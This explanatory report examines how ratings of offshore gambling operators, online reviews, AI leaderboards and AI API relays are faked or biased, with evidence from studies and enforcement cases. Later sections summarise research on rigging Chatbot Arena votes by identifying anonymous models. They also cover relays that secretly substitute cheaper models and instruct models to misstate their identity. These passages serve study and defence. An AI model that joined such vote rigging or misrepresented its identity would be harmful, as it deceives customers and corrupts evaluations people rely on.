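Alderney at least investigated Full Tilt and revoked its licences, but other offshore licences offer customers far less protection. Play the Game's *Explosion in offshore licence providers* (2026) describes them as largely worthless to customers, because a licence from a distant island gives a bookmaker no right to operate in the customer's country. Operators still buy these licences because they reassure customers and give banks and payment companies an excuse to deal with the operators.

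Curaçao, a Caribbean island, used to let four companies sell gambling sub-licences with minimal official oversight, but a new law has abolished that system. Many operators left at first, often for Anjouan, an island in the Comoros off East Africa, though operators have recently begun moving back. A few gamblers have won court cases against operators in Curaçao, so its licences have been of some use to customers.

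An Anjouan licence costs less than €20,000 for the initial application. The number of licence holders grew from fewer than 500 in 2025 to more than 1,300 by February 2026. The licensing body employs only a handful of people. The body issued stricter rules in January 2026, but industry sources told Play the Game that they had seen no sign of enforcement. At least three competing bodies have claimed to license gambling from Anjouan. Play the Game also reports that many offshore "commissions" and "boards" are private businesses with no connection to the local authorities.

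A licence can help customers recognise an honest seller if cheats can't get one or are likely to lose it. Anjouan's licence seems to meet neither condition. A casino holding $1 million of customers' money wouldn't return it to keep a €20,000 licence, even if it expected to lose the licence otherwise. For another €10,000, the operator can hire a nominee shareholder and director to hide the real owner. Customers may then find it harder to learn who owns a licensed casino than an unlicensed one.

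A rating site could help by grading the licences themselves, for example by recording how often each issuer revokes one. Simply awarding points for having any licence would make things worse. Choi counted an offshore licence as one of three signs that a gambling site was reliable, and found no detectable relationship between the resulting score and visits, perhaps because most sites had nearly all the signs.

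### Did private certifiers keep the market orderly?

In *The Truth about Online Gambling*, Minton (2009) argued that governments abroad and private certifiers already supervised online betting, so it was not a "Wild West". She wrote for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank. Her main example was eCOGRA, which certified more than 100 sites and said that none had ever had a scandal. She also pointed out that Absolute Poker had a government licence when its insiders cheated, and that case does show that an official regulator can be worse than a good private one.

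Her other evidence is weaker. She cites a study which found that private bodies matched or exceeded the standards of several European state regimes, but eCOGRA, then owned by three gambling groups, produced it with a betting trade association. When its managers bought out the three groups, eCOGRA (2011) said the change would make it "truly independent", which suggests that it hadn't been before. Full Tilt's collapse later that year and the recent boom in Anjouan licences also make it hard to call the wider market orderly.

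eCOGRA's own members may well have behaved better than most. In 2013 it investigated only about three complaints for each operator it had accredited. But a casino that plans to cheat has little reason to apply for an audit, so much of the difference could come from who joined. The seal may have helped customers find honest casinos without making any casino more honest. It certainly gave eCOGRA no power over those that stayed out. In the first half of 2006, 83 of the 265 complaints it received were about casinos and poker rooms it hadn't accredited, and it had no authority to take them up.

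## How are reviews and rankings faked?

A casino that no certifier would accept can still post praise for itself on a review page. Sellers can also attack rivals, pay customers for good reviews, open hundreds of accounts to vote with, or tune a product to do well on a test. Researchers can rarely prove that a particular review is fake, so most compare places where faking is easy or tempting with places where it isn't.

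### Hotels that reviewed their neighbours

In 2011 anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through its site in the previous six months. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compared the two sites' reviews of 2,931 American hotels. The sites attract different travellers, so a gap between their reviews is weak evidence of fakery. The paper therefore tested whether the gap was wider for hotels with more reason to fake reviews.

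Researchers expected small hotel owners to post more fake reviews than large hotel companies. A fake review helps only one hotel, but a company caught posting it may be punished at all its hotels. When an executive at one Irish hotel was caught soliciting positive reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the same group.

The results fitted this theory. Mayzlin and colleagues estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews, 30 of them with one or two stars, so six more negative reviews could do real damage.

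In PhocusWire's *TripAdvisor responds to a provocative study of bogus online reviews*, a TripAdvisor representative disagreed, citing travellers' comments about personalised service and value. If TripAdvisor's users liked small independent hotels more than Expedia's did, that could explain the additional praise, but it wouldn't easily explain the bad reviews of neighbouring hotels.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied Yelp, using the reviews that its software had filtered out as a stand-in for fakes. Filtered reviews were more common for restaurants that were independent, had low ratings or had more close competitors. This method misses any fakes that got past the filter.

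An anonymous relay operator has even less reputation to lose than a small hotel owner, because it belongs to no chain whose reputation could suffer and may be able to change its name.

### A full refund for five stars

Some sellers pay real customers to write reviews. Research assistants for *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) joined private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day the researchers found about 23 groups with around 16,000 members each, although many people probably belonged to several. Facebook sometimes deleted the groups, but they soon reappeared.

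A typical deal worked like this:

1. The seller posted a picture of the product, and an interested member replied by private message.
2. The seller told the reviewer which words to search for on Amazon, because a direct link might have alerted Amazon.
3. The reviewer bought the product at full price, so the review would carry a "Verified Purchase" label.
4. The reviewer waited, ideally ten days, then posted a detailed five-star review, preferably with photos.
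5. The seller refunded the price through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24.

Sellers recruited only Americans with a history of reviews. So the reviewers were real people who had bought the product, although many never used it or even opened the box.

He and colleagues followed about 1,500 of these products. Their later overview, *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, reports that after recruiting began, average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20.

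Many sellers cut prices and advertised more at the same time, so the reviews may not have caused all of that increase. In March 2020, Amazon suddenly deleted far more reviews than usual, and sellers who had recruited reviewers just before or during the purge got little or no boost in ratings. Using these sellers as a comparison group, the researchers estimate that fake reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%.

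The benefit didn't last after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. Average ratings fell from 4.4 stars to 4.1 within eight weeks, one-star reviews became more common, and sales declined. Most of these sellers were probably hiding poor quality, because new products showed the same decline. Some economists had argued that sellers of good new products might buy reviews just to get noticed, but buyers of those products would have stayed happy.

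### What fakes cost buyers

In *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested how fake reviews affect shoppers' choices. They asked 10,000 people in Britain to choose among five equally priced products on a website resembling Amazon. Participants had a chance of winning the product they picked, so they had some reason to choose well. The study's funder, the consumer group Which?, had tested the products and labelled one a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but shoppers couldn't see these labels.

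When shoppers saw only informative reviews, about 10.5% chose the bad product. Inflating its star rating raised that share by 5.8 percentage points, and adding fake written reviews raised it by about six more. Even sloppy fake reviews, such as those whose writers admitted to being paid, had a similar effect. People who shopped online often were more easily misled than people who rarely did.

Akesson and colleagues then asked another 1,000 people, who had accurate information, how much each product was worth to them. By that measure, inflated star ratings and fake review text together cost shoppers about 12 cents for each dollar spent.

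*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) estimates a much smaller loss of $0.24 per purchase, or about 1% of the typical price, using a model of Amazon's market built with the products from the Facebook groups. The experiment put a heavily promoted bad product in front of every shopper and held prices fixed, whereas in the model shoppers have many more choices and honest sellers lower their prices to compete with the cheats.

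Honest sellers bear the cost of those lower prices. According to UCLA Anderson Review, unit sales of products that bought reviews rose by an average of 27.2%, while honest sellers lost customers and profits. Gandhi and colleagues also found that shoppers knew roughly how common fake reviews were but were bad at telling which products had them. This can lead to adverse selection, because buyers discount every seller's good reviews.

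Whether fake reviews also hurt Amazon evidently depends on details of the paper's model. In the 2024 version, Amazon would lose a little revenue if it removed all the fakes. The 2025 version concludes that fake reviews ultimately harm the platform, but that its incentives to police them are still limited.

### Reviews written by machines

Sellers can now have a language model write fake reviews instead of recruiting people. For *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) took 25 real Amazon reviews and had ChatGPT write 25 more, telling it to include slang and an occasional typo. They asked 288 British adults to tell the real reviews from the fakes. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing, and caught only 36% of the fakes.

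People have never been very good at spotting fake reviews. *Combat AI With AI* (2023) describes earlier studies in which their accuracy averaged 52% and 57%, and another in which the best judge scored 65%. But each fake used to take a person time to write, and a language model can produce thousands of different ones for very little money.

Meng and colleagues found that people distrusted glowing reviews and were more easily fooled by fake negative ones, which helps anyone attacking a rival. Seven chatbots were no better than people at detecting fake reviews, and one of them, Grok-3, classified every review as real.

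Some software built to detect machine writing does much better. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), which summarises research by Jabarian and Imas, reports near-zero error rates for the commercial detector Pangram. Open-source alternatives wrongly flagged up to 78% of human writing as machine-written. The Decoder adds that two other commercial detectors struggled with very short texts and with tools that disguise machine writing.

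Length matters because customers seldom write much. The reviews in that study were 80–130 words long, according to Chicago Booth, while the real Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined averaged 30. Detectors may also do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026) trained a detector that was almost perfect on machine-written business reviews like those in its training data but did worse on a different collection of texts.

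A machine-written review may also be honest, since a real customer might ask a chatbot to tidy up a complaint. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that even the better detectors classified some peer reviews as machine-written when academics had only used AI to polish them. A bribed customer, meanwhile, might write a false review without using AI at all.

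Pangram, which sells a detector for AI-written text, ran nearly 30,000 reviews of Amazon bestsellers through it and reported that 93% of those flagged as AI-written were labelled "Verified Purchase". The company benefits if people worry about machine-written reviews. Its finding shows that the label doesn't keep machine-written text out, but it doesn't show how many of the reviews were fake.

*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) provides the best evidence from a working review site. It uses 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 to compare the weeks before and after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices. If people were using AI to write fakes, unverified reviews should have changed more than verified ones, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction.

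Unverified reviews did become slightly harsher. Compared with verified reviews, their average rating fell by 0.017 stars, and the share with one star rose by about a third of a percentage point. New models seemed to drive the change, while price cuts did not. Lerman and colleagues suggest that firms were attacking competitors, but note that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake criticism.

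The effect is small and reflects only the change in the week after each event, not the total amount of machine-written text. It could also come from genuine unhappy customers using the new models to write their complaints. The reviews didn't become measurably more alike, though one might expect them to if much more of the text came from the same models.

### Stars and votes from many accounts

Many AI products have no written reviews, so people judge them by simpler signs of popularity. On GitHub, users can give a software project a star. Developers often take a large number of stars as a sign that others trust the project, but sellers offer stars in bulk.

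Hao He, Haoqin Yang and colleagues, in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2025), searched GitHub's public records for accounts that did almost nothing except give a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at about the same time. They found about six million suspicious stars, with a sharp rise in 2024. Many of the projects that received them were short-lived and spread malware, often disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. For other projects, fake stars attracted some real ones for less than two months and then became a liability, much as bought reviews did on Amazon.

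Votes are harder to fake when voters don't know which AI model they are voting for. Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, shows visitors answers to their question from two unnamed models and has them vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores like chess ratings. A model 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of their matchups.

Hiding the models' names from voters doesn't fully protect a leaderboard from manipulation. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. In their simulations, about a thousand votes were enough to change a model's position.

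Voting only when one's own model appears is slow, because a given model takes part in only about 1% of contests. Min, Pang and colleagues describe a quicker way in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025). The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can still affect the rank of the attacker's model, for instance by pulling down a close rival. An attacker who chose every vote for its effect on that rank could move the model up several places with only hundreds of votes. These researchers too used past data rather than attacking the live site. Huang and colleagues worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences, including checks for bots and limits on how fast an account can vote.

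### Private tests and the best of 27 tries

A company can also climb a ranking without casting false votes. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Chatbot Arena. But Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from its public release. When the site tested the public version, that version ranked around 32nd. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their rules.

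*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, argued that the problem went beyond one model. Some large companies could test many versions privately, then release the one that did best. The researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4.

A model's maker can gain by testing many versions and picking the one with the highest score, even if they are all equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. Suppose luck typically moves a score up or down by ten points (a standard deviation of ten). The highest score among 27 identical models would then be about 20 points too high on average.

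Private testing also gives a company more of Arena users' questions and votes. In one of the paper's experiments, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%, without a similar gain on a general knowledge test. Such a model does get better at what Arena users like, but a buyer might wrongly assume that it has improved as much at everything else.

LMArena replied that it had announced its policy on private testing in March 2024 and that any company could submit models. It said it published scores only for publicly released models, so a company couldn't just report its highest score from testing. It also disputed some of the paper's figures, including the share of open models on the site.

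The reply is partly convincing. If a released model's score is based mostly on new votes, any boost from lucky results in private testing will fade. But new votes won't remove an advantage gained by tuning a model to voters' tastes, and a company that can afford 27 attempts has more chances to find what those voters like.

### Which defences reach an anonymous seller?

A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans creating, buying or selling fake reviews, including ones written by AI. It also bans businesses from passing off review sites they control as independent. Companies that knowingly break the rule can face fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

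In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies. The same month, it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool it had accused of generating false reviews for customers, because it said the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The rule may deter American sellers and review brokers. The FTC can't send a letter to a relay with no known owner, but it could still act against an American website that sells the relay fake reviews.

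Purchase checks don't require anyone to find the seller, but how well they work depends on who handles the money. A fake guest on Expedia had to pay by card through a company that the hotel didn't control, whereas a relay takes its own payments. Suppose a rating site accepts reviews only from people who can show a receipt, and the smallest purchase is $5. A relay's operator could buy from itself 200 times, post 200 good reviews, and get the $1,000 back, apart from any payment fees. Two hundred bad reviews of a rival would cost the operator the full $1,000, because the rival keeps the money. Purchase checks on relays should therefore work better against attacks on rivals than against self-praise.

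Making accounts harder to establish works against both. A rating site can give little weight to new accounts, require a long history of varied reviews or charge a small deposit. The site doesn't need to know who the seller is to do any of this. But these measures also burden real customers, and recruiters on Facebook easily found Americans with established Amazon accounts.

Filters also screen reviewers, and an account's activity may be a better sign of fakery than the text of its reviews. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, most of them found by automated systems that look for unusual or coordinated activity. Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* states that the company blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fakes in 2025. Neither figure includes fakes that went undetected.

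Deleting fake reviews quickly matters as much as identifying them accurately. Amazon deleted about half the reviews of the products in the Facebook study, but it took more than 100 days on average, and by then the sellers had made the additional sales. The purge of March 2020 shows that quick deletion can remove most of the benefit to sellers. A relay could collect deposits and close in less than 100 days, so a slow filter would do little to protect the relay's customers.

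A rating site could also punish a seller that has fake reviews by lowering its rating or removing it from the list. This is risky when anyone can buy reviews for any seller, because a dishonest seller could buy obviously fake five-star reviews for an honest competitor and then report them. Unless the site can trace who paid for the reviews, deleting them is safer than punishing the seller.

A rating site can warn readers about fake reviews without any information about the seller. In the British shopping experiment, a notice that some reviews were false, with tips on spotting them, cut the harm from fakes by 44%. The notice named no product, so even a small rating site could copy it. However, a general warning can also make buyers doubt true reviews, which makes it harder for an honest relay to charge the higher price that good service requires.

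## Who pays the rating sites, and does it bias them?

Testing sellers, filtering out fake reviews and pursuing complaints cost money, but most readers expect a rating site to be free. Somebody else usually pays, often the sellers.

### Where the money comes from

| Who pays | What brings in more money | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Readers, through subscriptions or fees | Ratings that readers find worth buying | Tests of popular products only |
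| Rated sellers, for tests, certificates or data | More sellers applying and coming back | Leniency, since a seller that fails may go elsewhere |
| Rated sellers, through commissions | More readers signing up with sellers that pay well | Praise for generous sellers and silence about the rest |
| A sister business that competes with the rated sellers | Customers leaving rivals | Harshness towards rivals |
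| Donors, including volunteers | Whatever donors like | Gaps where donors have no interest, and tests that stop when the money does |

Readers have the best reason to want accurate ratings, but it is hard to make them pay because one subscriber can share a list of bad relays with everyone else, and people who chose a relay to save money are unlikely to subscribe. One way around this is api-relay-audit's *AI API Relay Security Audit*, a free program that customers run on their own computers. Each test costs the customer about 20 to 50 cents in usage charges. The program's makers don't need income from relays, but each customer learns about only one relay on one day.

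An affiliate commission is a fee that a seller pays a website for each customer the site sends. A site that recommends the sellers who pay it most could end up recommending cheats, even if nobody asks it to lie, because cheating can leave a seller more money for commissions. The relay in an earlier example could save $8 a month per customer by substituting a cheaper model and give half of that to a review site. For 1,000 customers, the site would earn an extra $4,000 a month, which an honest relay charging the same price might be unable to match.

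A rating site also has a reputation to protect, so the honesty condition applies to it too. But readers can punish a bad rating only if they find out it was wrong. Customers may blame the site that recommended a relay if they lose a deposit, but not if the relay gives them a cheaper model without their knowing. A site therefore probably risks least by biasing its ratings of hidden qualities, which readers most need help judging.

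### DeepDotWeb's share of the drug trade

DeepDotWeb published reviews of darknet markets alongside links to them, according to The Washington Times (2021). Ordinary search engines don't list these markets, and a visitor needs the exact address, so a directory was very useful. Each link contained a code identifying DeepDotWeb. When a reader opened an account through the link, the market paid DeepDotWeb a percentage of what it made from that reader's purchases.

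The U.S. Department of Justice's *Administrators of DeepDotWeb Indicted for Money Laundering Conspiracy* reports that the site received about 8,155 bitcoin between November 2014 and April 2019, worth $8,414,173 at the time of each payment. Bitcoin's price then rose, and the money was worth about $15.5 million when the owners, Tal Prihar and Michael Phan, moved it out. At AlphaBay, 23.6% of all completed orders came from accounts opened through DeepDotWeb's links.

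A reviewer that brings in nearly a quarter of a market's orders could harm that market with a bad review, but DeepDotWeb would have lost its commission on any future customers it warned away. The markets that paid it included Agora, which later returned its users' money, and Wall Street Market, whose operators took about $11 million from users in 2019, according to US prosecutors. Until a market closes, a commission on sales pays a reviewer equally well whether the operators will return users' money or take it.

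The Justice Department said the pair were paid for links, but did not accuse them of changing reviews for money. Nobody seems to have compared the site's reviews with how the markets later behaved. The case proves a large conflict of interest, but not how much it distorted what readers saw.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *DeepDotWeb Administrator Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering Conspiracy* quotes a prosecutor as saying in March 2021 that the two men had "extracted a fee from each customer routed to these illegal sites". Prihar told the court he had carried on out of "danger-seeking and greed" after learning the business was illegal, TribLive reported. A judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison in January 2022, and he agreed to forfeit the $8,414,173. Phan was still in Israel, where extradition proceedings were under way, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DeepDotWeb Administrator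 Sentenced for Money Laundering Scheme*. The charge was for hiding the proceeds of illegal sales, not for misleading readers.

### Reviewers who profit from gamblers' losses

Many gambling review sites also depend on commissions. Casinos commonly pay them either a flat fee for each new depositor or a share of that player's losses. A site paid a share of losses earns more when the players it refers lose more.

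AskGamblers, which mediated the disputes described earlier, is part of this business. In a deal announced in December 2022, Catena Media sold it and two smaller sites to Gaming Innovation Group for €45 million. Both companies earned money by sending players to gambling operators. The complaint service can still be genuine, because recovering players' money attracts readers the site can send to casinos. But the site's owner can also profit by sending many new players to the same casino that a player complained about.

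Reviewers may also have their own grievances against casinos. eCOGRA's accountants searched Grand Privé's books for commissions owed to websites, not winnings owed to players. If a reviewer blacklists a casino over unpaid commissions, readers could easily think the casino hadn't paid its players.

Nobody seems to have measured how much commissions affect casino ratings. Researchers could compare a casino's grades from sites it pays with its grades from sites it doesn't, then check both against complaints. But sites might choose better casinos as partners, so the best evidence would come from how a site's grade for a casino changes when the casino starts or stops paying it.

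Some reviewers in other trades admit that money affects their lists. Website Planet's *Hostkey 評價與测试 2025*, a Chinese-language review of a web-hosting company, carries a notice that the site's rankings take account of its commercial agreements with providers as well as tests and user feedback. AIMultiple's *Discover Enterprise AI & Software Benchmarks* describes a list of AI products that is alphabetical within groups, "except the sponsors which are placed at the top". Readers can ignore the order of AIMultiple's list, but to correct for the agreements in Website Planet's rankings they would need to know how much weight the agreements carried.

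### A privacy seal that was bad news

Websites paid TRUSTe to certify that they followed its privacy rules. Edelman (2011) asked in *Adverse Selection in Online ‘Trust’ Certifications and Search Results* whether sites with the TRUSTe seal were safer.

For *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman took a list of more than 500,000 popular sites from a large internet provider and looked each one up in SiteAdvisor, a service that flagged sites for things like unwanted software and junk email. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others. The difference remained when he allowed for a site's popularity and, roughly, for its type. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

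Edelman attributes the result to adverse selection. An honest, well-known shop doesn't need a seal, while a site with something to hide may need one badly, and TRUSTe did little to keep such sites out. TRUSTe (2006) replied that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn certification, and that every successful applicant had to change something first.

The reply and the finding can both be true, because a certifier can screen out bad applicants and still certify a worse group than the sites that never applied. Suppose 100 sites apply, 15 of them bad, and TRUSTe rejects 12, including ten of the bad ones. Five of the 88 sites it certifies would then be bad, or 5.7%, more than double the rate among uncertified sites in Edelman's data.

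Stricter standards seem to have helped. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* found that certification by BBBOnline, a rival seal that demanded somewhat more from websites, had some positive but limited value. It also found a similar problem in search engines, where advertisements were more than twice as likely to lead to untrustworthy sites as the unpaid results for the same search.

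Edelman's comparison can't show that TRUSTe was lenient because websites paid it. But in 2014 the Federal Trade Commission said TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. Each recheck would have cost TRUSTe money and could have lost it a paying customer. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

### Bond ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for these grades by buying printed manuals. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

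In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the grades that Moody's and S&P gave the same bonds. During the four years when only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's grades were lower on average. After S&P started charging issuers too, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. This is what one would expect if agencies give higher grades to issuers that pay them, but it doesn't prove that the new grades were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before.

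The consequences were far larger in the market for mortgage bonds, which banks built from thousands of home loans. A bank could ask several agencies what grade they would give and hire the most generous. A few large banks supplied much of the business, so an agency that graded one bond strictly risked losing the chance to grade many later ones. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis reported that in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A that year.

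Fees weren't the only cause. The agencies' models badly underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide at once, and many investors who hadn't paid for any rating made the same mistake. But these were old, famous firms with much to lose, so the case is a warning against assuming that a rater's concern for its reputation will protect readers from its customers' influence.

### Changing the rule in Gujarat

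A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that a better payment rule can repair this kind of bias. Industrial plants there had to submit pollution audits by private firms, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, published in 2013, changed this for a randomly chosen group of plants for two years:

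1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer pick a friendly one.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the audit found.
3. Other engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Under the new rules, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. If emissions followed a bell curve, the average plant under the new rules would be cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old ones.

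The second result matters most for a rating site, because it shows that honest ratings can change what sellers do as well as what buyers believe. But a regulator could penalise or close these plants after an honest audit, while an anonymous relay may face no such threat after an honest review. Duflo and colleagues' experiment also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show, for example, how well random assignment would work without repeat measurements.

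### Who is behind the relay testers?

Most sites that test AI relays are new, and their finances are much less visible than those of TRUSTe or Moody's.

BazaarLink tests relays for secret model substitution and also sells access to AI models, so it would like to attract customers who are worried about a rival. It is unusually open about this conflict of interest. In its *ai8.my probe report*, it accuses a named relay of substitution, states that it is "a market participant", and offers to correct mistakes. The page for its *AI API Relay Integrity Test*, where customers can check a relay, also advertises BazaarLink's services.

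BazaarLink says that wrongly accusing an honest seller is worse than missing a dishonest one, and that it withholds judgement when evidence is weak. Its published results are consistent with this policy. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports signs of substitution at only 10 of 171 resellers, a low count if the company were trying to frighten customers away from competitors. BazaarLink also published its detection software, so outsiders could run similar tests on its own service. Those tests would be worth running because, by the table's reasoning, BazaarLink would be lenient towards itself as well as harsh towards rivals.

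TokenScanAI promises much more independence. Its *TokenAPI Scan* says that the service runs no relay, takes no sponsorship from anyone it measures and sells no places in its ranking. It also says that the "maintainers" of its GitHub account operate and fund the service, but it doesn't name them, and the account shows no public members.

Readers can't check a promise like this, because nothing on the page would reveal it if one of the maintainers owned a relay. TokenScanAI itself treats an operator's anonymity as a sign that a relay may disappear with its customers' money, and readers could reasonably apply the same test to TokenScanAI. The maintainers may have a good reason to stay anonymous, since relay operators might threaten people who expose them. But TokenScanAI also keeps its detection software and scoring weights secret, so readers can't fully check how it produces its ratings.

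GatewayBench opened to submissions through Check4U.ai in May 2026. Cobo, a company that holds cryptocurrency for businesses, published the announcement, *The Shadow API Market Gets an Audit Layer* (2026), on its website. In it, Cobo invites relays to take part and appear on a public leaderboard, and presents the framework as a way for strong sellers to turn technical integrity into "market proof". Cobo doesn't say who owns or funds GatewayBench, whether relays pay to enter, or how it is connected to the project itself. Many relays accept cryptocurrency, so some could become Cobo's customers, but nothing in the announcement shows that this affects the scores.

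It is also unclear who owns or funds hvoy.ai and cctest.ai, two other sites that check relays. api-relay-audit compares both sites to its own program and notes that hvoy.ai publicly ranks more than 40 relays, but it gives no information about either site's income. It competes with both sites, so it benefits from drawing attention to what they don't test.

A related conflict affects rankings of lawful gateways such as OpenRouter. *New benchmark* (Tice, 2026) introduces a daily index of models and prices at 12 gateways, run by the company ComputeSDK. ComputeSDK also charges for a platform where gateways can get private runs of its public tests and some unpublished tests, so the companies it ranks are potential customers. Those companies can also use good results in their marketing. LLM Gateway's *Ranked #1 on an Independent AI Gateway Benchmark*, for example, advertises a first place in ComputeSDK's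 tests. There is no sign that LLM Gateway paid for it, and ComputeSDK has published the code and past results, so readers can rerun the test.

### Arena's customers are the companies it ranks

LMArena, now called Arena, is the best-known AI leaderboard and has the clearest finances. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and started selling evaluations to AI companies and other businesses in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that annualized revenue from this service rose from $30 million in January 2026 to $100 million by June.

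Investors have added much more. LMArena announced $150 million in January 2026 from investors including Felicis, Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment arm. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures then led a $200 million round that valued the company at $3.1 billion. Khosla was an early backer of OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a 2025 funding round for Anthropic. Both investors have therefore had money in LMArena and in an AI developer whose models it ranks.

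When it launched the paid service, LMArena said it would judge all public models by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It has some safeguards against simply selling a high score. It hides the models' names from voters, and it publishes its ranking software and part of its data so outsiders can check scores. There is no evidence that LMArena has changed a score for a customer.

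Even if Arena counts every vote honestly, its ranking could favour its best customers, because companies that buy more evaluations may learn more about voters' tastes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy dated 30 April 2026, still allows private testing of several unreleased versions, and Arena shares users' conversations with the companies to help them improve. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI tested GPT-5 there under the name "summit" before releasing it.

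Arena also shows the best models to users more often. In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena said it does this to give users a better experience, regardless of who made the models. The largest companies often have several of the best models, so they see more of users' questions. Arena's critics had an interest of their own, since the corresponding authors quoted by the programmer Simon Willison worked at Cohere, whose models appear on the leaderboard. That conflict doesn't make their data wrong, but the data deserve the same scrutiny as Arena's.

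According to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, Arena now also uses its votes to train a sister product called Max, which decides which AI model should answer a customer's request. This could give Arena a stake in which models receive those requests. Design Arena, a smaller site with a similar name, has the same kind of problem because its main paying customers are the AI companies it ranks, according to Sacra's *Design Arena conflict of interest*.

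### A common pool for AI raters

Gujarat's rules would suit Arena fairly well. AI companies could pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales, and the fund could buy the same number of tests for each company. A company would then gain nothing by threatening to switch testers. A second group of testers could repeat a random sample of the tests, and the fund could pay the original testers more if their results were confirmed.

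Anonymous relays are unlikely to pay into such a fund, so someone else would have to. Anthropic and OpenAI could afford to, but they don't want people to use relays and might prefer testers who find fault with the relays. Universities or large groups of developers would have less reason to favour either side, though they would be paying for results that everyone else could read for free.

The repeat measurements are easier to copy because they don't require a relay's permission. A second tester can buy the same service under another name and check a random sample of the first tester's verdicts. If BazaarLink, TokenScanAI and GatewayBench checked one another this way, a site would find it harder to hide bias toward its friends or against its rivals, even if readers never learned who owned the site.

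## What happened when AI resellers were tested and ranked?

Rating sites can check one another's verdicts only if their tests work. An outside tester sees only the answers, the bill and a few technical details, as any customer does, and the relay can alter all of them. Four groups had nevertheless published audits by November 2026 of which models relays seemed to be using.

### How to tell which model answered

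Asking a model its name doesn't reliably identify it, because a relay can add a hidden instruction to give a false name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba to call themselves Meta's LLaMA, and the models generally did.

Testers look instead for behavior that is harder to fake. They use fingerprint questions, which different models answer in different but consistent ways. *KBF* (2026) takes these questions from the edge of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model is likely to answer differently. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, wrote similar questions for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. For each model, they kept 25 questions that the genuine model usually got right and at least two of three cheaper models usually got wrong. They then asked each question five times through a relay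 and five times through the official service. At one relay, the model sold as Opus got 70% right, compared with 99% on Anthropic's own service.

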